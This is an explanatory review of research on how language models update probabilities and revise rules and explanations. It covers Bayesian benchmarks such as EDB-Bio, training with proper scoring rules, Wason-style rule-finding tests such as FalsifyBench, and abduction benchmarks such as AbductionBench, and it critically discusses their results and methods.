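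Random variation between answers makes overreaction look worse than it is. Most models gave only one answer at each stage, so a model that would say 0.60 on one run and 0.70 on another, given identical evidence, can appear to have updated by about 1.9 dB through chance alone. The paper acknowledges that such noise pulls β towards zero. Averaging several answers at each stage before computing the updates would reduce the problem.

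A model can update too much on single results and still move little overall if its updates in opposite directions cancel. After 16 results, the evidence had moved Claude's log-odds towards the truth by an average of only 1.4 dB, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. Qwen3 without reasoning moved furthest towards the truth, by 4.4 dB, but it also had the worst Brier score.

Models were also partly wrong about which results mattered. Judged against a ranking by expert biologists, all of them gave too little weight in the drug experiments to results from other drugs that work the same way. Claude gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's overall effect relative to more specific measurements. The paper says some of these disagreements may come from faults in the experts' ranking.

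### Order and conflicting results

EDB-Bio includes two tests of whether a model combines the same evidence consistently. One tests the effect of order by placing one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among nine uninformative ones. The first-position bias is the model's log-odds when the strong result comes first, minus its average log-odds when that result comes later.

The composition test pairs a supporting result with an artificial one with the opposite effect. The model receives each result alone and then both together. If the two results are worth +6 and −5 dB separately, they should be worth +1 dB together. The table shows the average departure from this sum, along with the forecasting scores. Ibis0 is the paper's name for its versions of Qwen3-30B trained on EDB-Bio.

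| Model | Brier score | Correct ranking of pairs | First-position bias (dB) | Composition error (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 66% | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 70% | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 74% | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 77% | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 73% | −0.27 | 0.98 |
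| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 82% | +1.01 | 4.16 |

GPT-5.6-Sol had no detectable order bias and the smallest composition error, but its forecasts were worse than always predicting 0.5. The Ibis0 classifier, which outputs a probability directly instead of writing it as text, had the best Brier score but also the largest order bias, and its slope β was only 0.41.

The composition error is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the order bias. Weights of evidence add up only when the results are independent, and these two results are opposite effects in otherwise identical experiments. A biologist who saw both might reasonably conclude that the measurement was unreliable and trust neither, in which case the right joint weight would differ from the sum.

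### Why calculation goes better than judgment

Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small open model, matched the Bayesian agent in the simple version of ProteinWorld, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, both reasoning at high effort, failed to beat a constant forecast on EDB-Bio. The difference in results therefore isn't due to weaker models being tested on EDB-Bio.

The ProteinWorld prompt contains everything needed for the right answer. A model with enough steps can apply the formula and check the arithmetic, and a program can do the parts that are too long to write out. For encorafenib, a model first has to know how often a drug that affects a gene in one type of cell has the same effect in another. If it guesses that number wrongly, the posterior will be wrong even if the calculation is correct. Longer reasoning can't supply a missing fact about cancer cells, and Python can help only by estimating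 it from a suitable dataset.

A simple statistical model shows how much such data can help. The paper's model, trained on the numbers from the drug experiments without the names of the genes, drugs or cell lines, had a Brier score of 0.221 on that field, compared with 0.338 for both GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude. Platt scaling, which adjusts probabilities using known outcomes, improved their scores to 0.219 and 0.223, about the same as the simple model's. Both the training and the scaling use past outcomes to estimate how far numbers like these should be trusted, information the language models had not been given.

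The two benchmarks also use different targets. ProteinWorld compares a model's probabilities with the best posterior anyone could compute from the prompt, so a perfect reasoner would have a divergence of zero. EDB-Bio compares them with what an experiment found. Even an ideal forecaster would have a Brier score above zero on EDB-Bio, because the available results don't settle the answer. A fairer reference point than zero is 0.177, the score the best trained model achieved from the same evidence.

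### Training with proper scoring rules

Ibis0 learned from outcomes through a strictly proper scoring rule, a way of scoring forecasts in which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its actual credence. The Brier score is one. Suppose a forecaster believes a hypothesis with credence q but reports p. Its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome lacks this property. With a credence of 0.7, reporting 0.7 would give an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 would give 0.30. A model trained on that penalty would learn to overstate its confidence.

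Two versions of Ibis0 were trained by reinforcement learning, with one minus the squared error as the reward. The classifier was trained with a different proper scoring rule, based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. All three had Brier scores below 0.25 in every field. The version without written reasoning also came closest to updating by the right amount, with a slope of 0.89. Reasoning improved Qwen3's forecasts before training but made them slightly worse afterwards, which fits the view that this task depends more on experience than on calculation.

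The improvement only partly carried over to new fields. Classifiers trained on two fields and tested on the third kept 70% of the full improvement in Brier score for drug effects, 46% for genes that cancer cells need, and 26% for genetic variants. They had learned a better scale for their probabilities, but they ranked hypotheses in the new field no better than untrained Qwen3, within the margin of error. On drug effects and genetic variants, their Brier scores were 0.254 and 0.299, no better than always answering 0.5. Even the better scale may depend on the benchmark, because half of the hypotheses in every field were true. A field where only 5% are true would be a stricter test.

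Ibis0's beliefs can also guide the choice of experiments. One method used them to pick the experiment with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits of information, compared with at most 0.062 when any model, including Ibis0, was asked to name the most useful experiment. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the paper also used Ibis0's beliefs to measure the information gained, which favours a method that chooses by those beliefs.

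### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) trains a model to imitate the answers of a Bayesian program. In each of the main task's five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user always chooses according to the same hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without such training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

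The Bayesian program starts with a probability for every possible set of preferences. If a user picks an expensive direct flight over a cheap one with two stops, the program lowers the probability that price matters most. It then recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user. Early recommendations are often wrong because the program has seen few choices.

Gemma-2 9B learned more from these recommendations, although they are fallible, than from the user's actual choices. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model agreed with the program 84% of the time when trained on the program's recommendations and 69% when trained on actual choices. Guessing would give 33%. A likely reason is that the program's recommendation always follows from what the model has seen, while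 a user's first choice depends on preferences the model can't yet know, so the correct answer can look arbitrary.

Measuring agreement with the program favours the model that learned to imitate it, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also probed the networks' internal states to estimate what each model believed about the user's preferences. They then calculated the best recommendation from those beliefs. Using these recommendations raised the imitator's agreement only from 84% to 86%, so it was already using nearly all of the beliefs the probe could find. The other model's agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had inferred more about the user than its recommendations reflected, much like the models in BayesBench.

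The experimenters then altered the models' activations to resemble those for a user with a particular preference, such as a strong dislike of high prices. They checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. Counting both kinds of case equally, the imitator was right 77% of the time and the other model 52%, which is close to chance. Training on the program's guesses therefore seems to have changed both how accurate the model's beliefs were and how it used them.

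Qiu concludes that models can learn such reasoning skills from examples and apply them in new domains. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only flight recommendations, so their results don't show whether the internal changes also carry over. The simulated users always chose the flight that best fitted their preferences, so every choice had a definite likelihood for the model to learn. The new domain has to resemble the old one in this respect. Learning from flight choices may help a model interpret hotel choices, but it doesn't teach the model how much a result in lung cells reveals about stomach cells.

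## Induction: finding and revising a general rule

Suppose a model reads that trains left a station at 8:05, 9:05 and 10:05, and infers that one leaves at five past every hour. It should infer the same rule if the prompt lists the times in a different order or mentions the colour of each train. The rule should also fit every departure the model knows of. If a traveller then reports that no train left at 12:05, the model should change the rule, because one counterexample refutes a claim about every hour.

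More than one rule can meet these requirements. "Every hour, all day" and "every hour until noon" both fit the three departures. A model that chooses the first is wrong but not inconsistent, because the rule fitted all the evidence it had. The model would be inconsistent if it kept that rule after the traveller's report, or if it stated one rule as fact in one conversation and the other in the next. A preference for simple hypotheses narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee the right answer.

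To find out which rule is right, someone has to check a case where the two give different predictions, such as the 12:05. Choosing such cases and revising a rule after seeing the result are separate skills, but a single success rate usually depends on both.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960) describes a classic experiment on this skill. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by writing down other triples and their reasons for choosing them. After each triple, he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order."

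One student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four fitted the rule, and she announced that it was to start with any number and add two each time. The correct rule was any three increasing numbers. Every triple that fits her rule also fits that one, so she could not have discovered her mistake by testing only triples of this kind.

Only six students gave the right rule at their first announcement, while 22 gave a wrong one and one never announced a rule. For each student, Wason calculated the ratio of triples that contradicted the student's written reasons to triples that agreed with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six who were right and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. The six also tried more triples before announcing a rule, 8.0 on average compared with 3.7.

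### Which tests can refute a rule

Psychologists often call the losing strategy confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that this name confuses positive testing with seeking confirmation. A positive test tries a case that should fit the rule if the hypothesis is true, and a negative test tries one that shouldn't. Whether a test can refute the hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. The table shows this for someone who believes the rule is "increasing by 2".

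| True rule | Positive test that refutes the hypothesis | Negative test that refutes the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers (broader than the hypothesis) | None | 2-4-7, which fits |
| Three even numbers (overlaps with it) | 1-3-5, which doesn't fit | 4-6-2, which fits |
| Consecutive even numbers (narrower than it) | 1-3-5, which doesn't fit | None |

In Wason's experiment, the true rule was the broad one in the first row, so only negative tests could help. If it had been the narrow one in the last row, negative tests alone would not have helped.

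People usually don't know which row they are in, but Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are often the better bet. Let p be the share of all cases that have some property, and suppose the hypothesis picks out the same share. If it wrongly includes a share e of all cases, it must also wrongly leave out a share e. Then

chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis = e / p

chance that a negative test refutes it = e / (1 − p)

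The first is larger whenever p is below one half. Suppose 100 of 1,000 stars have planets, and an astronomer's hypothesis predicts planets around 100 stars, 60 of which have them. Observing one of those 100 stars has a 40% chance of refuting the hypothesis, compared with only about 4% for one of the other 900.

This argument fails in Wason's task because the hypothesis is much narrower than the true rule. About one triple in six is in increasing order, but only a tiny fraction go up by exactly two. A high share of positive tests is therefore a fault only if the tester has reason to think the hypothesis is too narrow.

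### FalsifyBench

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapted the task to language models, using categories of things instead of numbers. In one game, GPT-5.2-Chat had to find the property shared by a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (a sense organ in fish) and a third eye. It tested other sense organs, which fitted, and wrongly guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors". Two turns later it tried heart, kidney and lung to check whether the property was broader than sensing. They fitted, and it correctly guessed that the property was being a body part.

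The examples always come from a subcategory of the hidden category, so a natural first guess is too narrow, as in Wason's task. The player has 20 turns and can use each one either to test three items or to guess the rule. A separate instance of the same model judges the tests and guesses.

Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% and GPT-OSS-120B 68%, while the best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Even with reasoning, the smallest models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, won only 12% and 21%, less than any model without reasoning.

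Models that relied more on positive tests won less often, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66–82% for the models without reasoning. The pattern also appeared within single models. GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were 20% positive in the games it won and 50% positive in the games it lost. Differences in general ability between models therefore can't fully explain the correlation.

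Hard games could still explain part of the correlation. When the hidden category was "artifact" (a man-made object), models won least often and used the most positive tests. They may have lost because the category is varied and hard to name, and used positive tests for lack of a better strategy. The correlation also depends on the design, since Bertolazzi and colleagues deliberately chose games in which negative tests work best. It could reverse in games where first guesses are too broad.

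Mistakes by the judge seem to matter less. A person checked one test and one guess from each game, and the researchers found no clear effect of judging errors on success after accounting for the share of positive tests.

The researchers analyzed the games turn by turn to check whether negative tests were the useful ones. GPT-5-Mini classified each hypothesis as identical to the hidden category, narrower, broader, partly overlapping or separate. For almost every model, more than half of the hypotheses were too narrow. Tests refuted the hypothesis being tested 59% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B, 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 18% for Llama-4-Maverick. This refutation rate had a correlation of −0.94 with the share of positive tests, so negative tests did produce most of the refutations in these games.

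However, refuting hypotheses is not enough to win, because a player that has ruled out one category still has to think of a better one. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its hypotheses more often than GPT-5.2-Chat but won fewer games. Hypotheses that partly overlapped with the hidden category, instead of lying inside it, were more common in lost games than in won ones. For GPT-5.2-Chat, their share was 27 percentage points higher in lost games.

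Lost games also contained more hypotheses about the words themselves, such as the number of syllables. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one in 92% of the games it lost. Part of this is due to length, since a lost game lasts all 20 turns, while this model's wins took fewer than six on average and so gave it fewer chances to propose one. The spelling of an item's name also shouldn't affect a rule about what the item is, though the prompt did not rule out properties of words.

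### Measuring and reducing confirmation bias

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) again used number triples but varied the hidden rule. Each starting triple fits four rules, and each rule is the right answer in one game. For example, the numbers −9, 55, −71 are all odd, the middle one is the largest, their signs are mixed, and at least one is a multiple of 3. A model that always guessed "all odd" first would be right in only one of these four games, although all four start with the same triple.

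The model states a guess and then tests a triple, 45 times in all. The measure of confirmation bias is

I:C = (tests that contradict the current guess) / (tests that agree with it)

counted up to the first correct guess. A lower ratio means more bias. If a model whose guess is "all odd" tests 3-5-7, 1-9-11 and 2-4-6, its ratio is 1/2. To classify the tests, another language model turns each guess into a short program, which then checks the triple.

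With the basic prompt, all eleven models had ratios below 1, ranging from 0.14 to 0.72. (Three Qwen3 models are counted twice, once with reasoning and once without.) Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but when Qwen3-32B reasoned first, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

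The ratio doesn't measure whether the model meant to challenge its guess. Suppose a model guesses that all three numbers end in 1, and then tests triples at random. Only about one in a thousand will fit the guess, so the ratio will be very high and the model will look almost free of bias. FalsifyBench avoids this problem by classifying tests by the player's apparent intention, but it relies on a model to interpret the player's explanation.

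Jhaveri and colleagues tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people:

- **Think-in-Opposites:** the prompt tells the model to pick a feature of the last example and test a triple that is opposite in that respect.
- **Dual-Goal:** the model has to find two rules, one for triples called DAX, which fit the original rule, and one for triples called MED, which don't.

Klayman and Ha describe an earlier experiment in which participants succeeded much more often with the DAX and MED labels, even though they used fewer negative tests than usual. The participants ran positive tests of both rules, and a positive test of the MED rule is a negative test of the DAX rule.

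According to the abstract of *Failing to Falsify*, these prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average, but that average covers only the six models that reasoned before answering. In the other five, Think-in-Opposites raised success by about 6 points and Dual-Goal lowered it by about 6, with no significant change in the I:C ratio.

The researchers also trained two Qwen3 models on tests the same models had produced under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, so that they would test this way without being told to. The table shows percentage success rates before and after this training, and asterisks mark statistically significant gains.

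| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Number rules | 21 → 35 | 41 → 64* |
| Blicket test | 32 → 34 | 57 → 77* |
| AIME 2025 | 33 → 60* | 73 → 80 |
| BeyondAIME | 30 → 40* | 52 → 54 |

In the Blicket test, the model places objects on a machine to find out which ones can switch it on, and whether the machine needs at least one of them, all of them or exactly one. The other two tasks are sets of competition mathematics problems. If the model gets a problem wrong, it learns only that its answer was incorrect, and it may try again up to five times.

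The evidence for transfer is uneven. Training on number rules significantly helped the larger model with the machine and the smaller one with mathematics, but it didn't significantly help either model with both. The larger model had less room to improve in mathematics. The smaller model's big gain on AIME 2025 amounts to eight problems in a set of only 30. On the machine, adding Think-in-Opposites to the prompt helped the larger model more than training, raising its success rate to 86%.

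### Poor tests and missed refutations

A model that tests only 8-10-12 and similar triples may keep giving "increasing by 2" as the rule. The model has collected poor evidence, but its rule fits all of that evidence. If the model is then told that 2-4-7 also fits the correct rule and still gives the same answer, it has failed to revise its rule in response to evidence. Neither a low success rate nor a high share of positive tests distinguishes these two faults.

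Wason's students showed some signs of the second fault. In 16 of 31 cases, the first triple a student tried after a wrong announcement still agreed with the rejected rule. Some of these students may have been testing something else, such as the order of the numbers. The fault is clearer in three students who, when told their rule was wrong, immediately announced the same rule in different words.

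In one game that it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat clearly failed to revise its hypotheses to fit the evidence. The hidden category was "artifact", and the examples were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. By turn 10 the model was considering man-made parts of engineered systems, which was nearly right. When the judge rejected this guess, the model switched to the idea that the words contain the letter "o", although "relay" doesn't. It reasoned that "chair", "car" and "computer" all contain an "o", but only "computer" does. All five of its hypotheses about spelling or syllables contradicted examples it had already seen.

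Some of these errors may come from misreading the words, because models process text as tokens rather than individual letters. That doesn't explain the model's later guess of "countable nouns". Rocks, trees and rivers are countable, and the judge had already said they didn't fit.

Models can also give up a rule too easily. Bertolazzi and colleagues found games in which a strong model had in effect identified the right category but then abandoned it or ran out of turns before guessing. A model is unstable under fixed premises if it drops a rule that fits every known case when no new case counts against it.

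Jhaveri and colleagues run each program they generate on the next triple, to see whether the test agrees with the guess. A tester could also run it on all the earlier triples, to measure how often a model states a rule that its own evidence has already refuted.

### Rule finding in newer models

The best models in these two studies, GPT-5.2-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are several releases behind the leading models of late 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, provides more recent evidence of how well models find rules by experimenting. It consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what the goal is, then use that knowledge on harder levels.

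In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes failures of both revision and stability. Opus solved the first level of one game while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus built on its mistaken theory and never recovered. In another game, GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect but kept returning to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of acting on what it had found.

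Four months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported far higher scores for this model, 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. In the adapted setup, at its highest reasoning effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It could hardly have been so efficient if it had wasted many actions on uninformative tests or kept acting on a refuted rule.

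In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write as the game goes on, while the adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the adapted one. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the standard setup, according to the news site The Decoder. Much of what looks like poor induction in the standard setup may therefore be a failure to keep track of a rule the model had already worked out.

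Astra's scores make it likely that current models would do much better on Wason-style games than the models in the two studies. The scores are less direct evidence of how a model revises a stated rule, because ARC-AGI-3 measures completed levels and the number of actions, and Opus completed a level with a false theory. The games are also deterministic, so a single unexpected result can refute a rule. A traveller's report that the 12:05 didn't run is weaker evidence against the timetable, because the train may have been cancelled that day.

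## Abduction: choosing and revising an explanation

Suppose you switch on the kitchen lamp and it stays dark. The bulb has probably burnt out. Then you notice that the fridge is silent, and a tripped circuit breaker becomes the better explanation because it accounts for both. But when you switch on the kettle, which is on the same circuit, it heats up, so the breaker can't have tripped. A burnt-out bulb is again the best explanation for the lamp, and the fridge is probably between cooling cycles.

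| Explanation | Dark lamp | Silent fridge | Working kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt-out bulb | Explains it | Doesn't explain it | Allows it |
| Tripped breaker | Explains it | Explains it | Conflicts with it |
| Burnt-out bulb and broken fridge | Explains it | Explains it | Allows it |

An explanation should fit the evidence, meaning it contradicts none of it, and the breaker explanation fails this test. It should also cover as many observations as possible, which favours the two faults in the last row. Simplicity counts against them, because they require two unrelated failures on the same evening. Coherence with background knowledge favours the bulb alone, since bulbs often fail and a working fridge is silent much of the time.

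According to *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, Gilbert Harman gave a similar list of criteria in 1965 but declined to elaborate on them. People can therefore reasonably rank the same explanations differently. Someone with a twenty-year-old fridge may find two faults more likely than one fault and a coincidence. Someone unsure of the wiring may keep the breaker explanation and conclude that the kettle is on another circuit. But nobody should keep the breaker explanation while accepting that the breaker controls the kettle, or give up the bulb explanation because it has started to rain.

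### Producing explanations and choosing among them

You can solve the lamp problem only if you think of the bulb, prefer it to the alternatives, and go back to it after trying the kettle. *Wiring the 'Why'* calls producing candidate explanations "generation" and choosing among them "selection". Revision repeats selection with more evidence, and requires new candidates if the evidence rules out all the old ones.

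Models are usually better at selecting an explanation than at generating one. In the survey's own tests, GPT-5.4 had the correct diagnosis among its top three 98.7% of the time when it ranked a given list, and 63.0% of the time when it generated the diagnoses itself.

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar gap, with average accuracy of 84.5% when models chose an explanation and 38.2% when they wrote one. It tested eight language models on 27 datasets from ten fields, including medicine, cybersecurity and detective stories. In one dataset, ART, models are given two observations and have to explain what happened in between. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since a model can guess the right option, while a written explanation has to match a reference answer.

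Choosing an explanation also requires working out what each candidate predicts. A model that doesn't infer that a tripped breaker would stop the kettle can't use a working kettle to rule out a tripped breaker. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), seven models scored between 0.88 and 1.00 when they were given each candidate's predictions, but between 0.51 and 0.74 when they had to derive the predictions themselves. In live sessions, scores ranged from 0.09 for GPT-4o to 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.6.

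Written reasoning helped with some tasks in *AbductionBench* and hurt with others. It raised Qwen-3.5-4B from 13% to 68% on a set of formal logic problems, but lowered Gemma-4-E4B from 40% to 3% on another formal task. A model can also reason towards one explanation and then give another. In a story about a murder in a department store, GPT-5.6-Luna noted that Justin had entered the fitting room at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04, which made him "a likely suspect". It then named Ed as the murderer, although its reasoning contained no argument for Ed over Justin. (The murderer was Justin.)

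### Whether models prefer simple explanations

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether models prefer simpler explanations, using a benchmark called INABHYD. Each problem describes a tree of invented categories, with statements such as "Every gergit is a dalpist", so knowledge of real animals can't help. The experimenters hide some facts about the tree, give the model observations that follow from them, and ask it to propose hypotheses that explain the observations.

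An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it exactly matches the simplest set of hypotheses. The benchmark also gives each answer a quality score:

quality = (average uses per hypothesis in the answer) / (average uses per hypothesis in the simplest set)

"Uses" counts how often a hypothesis serves as a step in explaining the observations. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained has a quality of 0.

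Sun and Saparov illustrate the score with real animals. The simplest set has three hypotheses, each used three times: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. Suppose a model keeps the first two but replaces the third with "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals", and adds "all cats are hairy". Its five hypotheses have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 uses, an average of 2 compared with 3 for the simplest set, so the answer's quality is 2/3, or 0.67.

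With one hidden fact and the smallest tree, every model was right more than 80% of the time. Accuracy depended much more on tree size when problems had several hidden facts. When the tree grew from one level to two, accuracy on these problems fell from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At four levels, a problem contained about 47 statements about the tree and 20 observations. The models still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but they rarely found the simplest set of hidden facts that did so.

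GPT-5.4 and o3 did better. On small trees, they explained all the observations almost every time but found the simplest set of hypotheses noticeably less often. On larger trees, their score for finding the simplest set fell more than their score for explaining the observations. Common errors across the models included reversing a relation ("all mammals are cats") and repeating an observation as its own explanation. Models also added redundant hypotheses, such as one about a subcategory when they had already applied it to the whole category.

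A hypothesis with a high quality score isn't always the best one. Suppose we observe that three gergits are noisy, and the hidden fact is that all gergits are noisy. If all gergits are dalpists, the hypothesis that all dalpists are noisy also explains all three observations by itself. The formula therefore gives it a perfect score of 1, even though it claims far more than the evidence supports.

To check the score against human judgment, three annotators chose the best of three hypotheses for each of 100 questions. The score matched the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based only on length. But the annotators had been told to look for concise hypotheses, so this result can't show how much weight people would give to simplicity without that instruction.

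### Abduction compared with deduction

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) turns deductive arguments into abductive ones by swapping the conclusion with a premise. For example, a prompt gives the rule that everything that was in the bag is white and the observation that these balls are white. The options are that the balls were in the bag, which is the best explanation, that they were not in the bag, or that neither is a good explanation. There are 216 such problems and 216 deductive counterparts. The table shows accuracy in percent for the two strongest models, with and without eight worked examples in the prompt.

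| Model and prompt | Abduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 41.7 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4, eight examples | 28.7 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3-70B, no examples | 37.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, eight examples | 75.5 | 84.7 |

"Neither" is the right answer to half of the abductive problems, so always choosing it would beat every result in the abduction column except Llama's 75.5%. Without examples, GPT-4 got none of these 108 problems right. In some of them, one option follows from the premises but doesn't explain anything. For example, if everything white was in the bag and these balls are white, then they were in the bag, but that doesn't explain why they are white. GPT-4 chose the deductive conclusion in every problem of this form.

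The study also tested for belief bias. All four models, with and without examples, were less accurate when the rule conflicted with common sense, as in "All things that are made in the sweet restaurant are spicy". The differences were small but consistent. For GPT-4 without examples, the difference was 12 percentage points, or eight problems out of 66. This bias is a clearer fault in deduction, where plausibility is irrelevant, than in everyday abduction, where an implausible rule is a good reason to look for another explanation. Here, though, the prompt told the models to take the rule as given.

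These results are weak evidence about current models. The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, and limited each answer to ten tokens, too few to include any reasoning.

Other studies also report lower scores for abduction than for deduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* pooled results from three earlier papers and found a median accuracy of 80.0% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. When the same model and method were tested on both deduction and abduction, they usually scored high on deduction and below 50% on abduction. A model's deduction score is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will do at abduction.

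The medians are weaker evidence that abduction is harder in itself, because the three kinds of inference were tested on different datasets. The survey advises caution for this reason. Even within abduction, scores can depend heavily on the dataset. In the survey's results, GPT-5.4 scored 99.6% on one formal task and 21.5% on another, a much wider gap than the one between the medians for deduction and abduction.

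### Evidence that arrives in stages

Of the 27 datasets in *AbductionBench*, 21 are static, meaning the model receives all the evidence at once. Five are interactive, meaning the model chooses questions or tests. In the one passive dataset, evidence arrives in a fixed order and the model can revise its answer along the way. This dataset tests revision most directly, because a wrong answer can't be due to a poor choice of questions.

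The dataset consists of 57 cases adapted from AthenaBench, a cybersecurity benchmark for identifying hacking groups. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about a group's profile, motives, techniques and past attacks. The model receives this evidence over four to six turns, usually four pieces at a time. After each turn it has to name one group, and it can see all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers. Each of the eight models worked through 50 cases once, for 400 runs in total.

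In 78.5% of the runs, the model named the same group at every turn. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one, while two went from correct to wrong. Gemini-3.8-Flash improved from 40% correct after the first turn to 44% at the end, and GPT-5.6-Luna from 24% to 30%. The other six models finished with the same accuracy they started with. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48% of its runs but never found the right group.

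Keeping the first answer is a failure only when that answer is wrong. The reported accuracies imply that the first answer was wrong in 326 runs and right in 74. The models therefore corrected about 2% of their wrong first answers, and in at least 242 of those 326 runs they never tried a different group.

*AbductionBench* concludes that models anchor on their first explanation. Missing knowledge could produce the same pattern, because a model that has never learned which group uses a certain technique can't use evidence of that technique to identify the group. To separate the two causes, a tester could give the model all the evidence at once in a new conversation. If the model then found the right group more often, its earlier answers had probably interfered. The benchmark doesn't include this comparison for these cases.

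The experimenters also disabled the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini, where it can't be turned off. The 78.5% figure therefore applies to models that answer almost immediately. A model that reasoned at each turn might compare the candidate explanations again, just as writing a short reason helped models handle withdrawn premises in the experiments by Park and colleagues. The test also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so we can't tell from it how often they would revise their explanations.

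Having to name a group after every turn may encourage a model to stick with an early guess. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) instead gives the model one piece of medical evidence per turn and lets it wait before choosing among ten candidate diagnoses. But the first diagnosis ends the case, so this design measures when a model commits to a diagnosis and cannot test whether it can revise one.

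### Anchoring in other tests

*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for defeasible reasoning, measures how often a model keeps its first answer in conversations where the correct answer changes. GPT-5.1 kept its first answer on 43% of problems about default rules, but on only 5% of problems about inherited properties. GPT-5-mini almost never kept its first answer on either type, while Gemma-4-E4B kept it on 64% of the inheritance problems. A single overall rate, even for one model, would hide these differences.

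The order of evidence can also affect which explanation a model chooses. *CLIMB* (2026) simulates consultations with patients who have two conditions at once. When both were equally severe, GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose symptoms came first about twice as often as the other. Its most common final answer included only the first condition, although the prompt told it not to stop at one. *CLIMB* suggests that models may treat diagnoses as competing explanations, so that evidence for one counts against the other.

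Graders in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) described a similar case. A model diagnosed an infection and kept that diagnosis through three rounds of evidence, but never identified the main diagnosis, a relapse of a blood disorder. The graders judged its treatment plan for the infection sound. The infection was a reasonable explanation for some of the evidence, but it didn't account for enough of it.

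Models can also collect decisive evidence too late. In one session from *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, an agent ran 24 experiments to diagnose a fault. The experiments it ran before committing to a diagnosis favoured the true explanation, but none was decisive. After it committed, its 22nd experiment refuted the diagnosis by giving a reading of 0.60 instead of the predicted 0.79, but the agent could no longer change its answer.

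The interactive tasks in *AbductionBench* suggest that starting with a relevant question or test helps a model reach the correct answer. Only 35% of runs began with one that a judge considered relevant to that answer. These runs ended correctly 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the others. The share of relevant actions also fell as runs went on, from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Some of this decline occurs because easy cases end early, leaving the hard ones. The judge also knew the correct answer, so it may have marked down questions that were sensible given what the model knew at the time.

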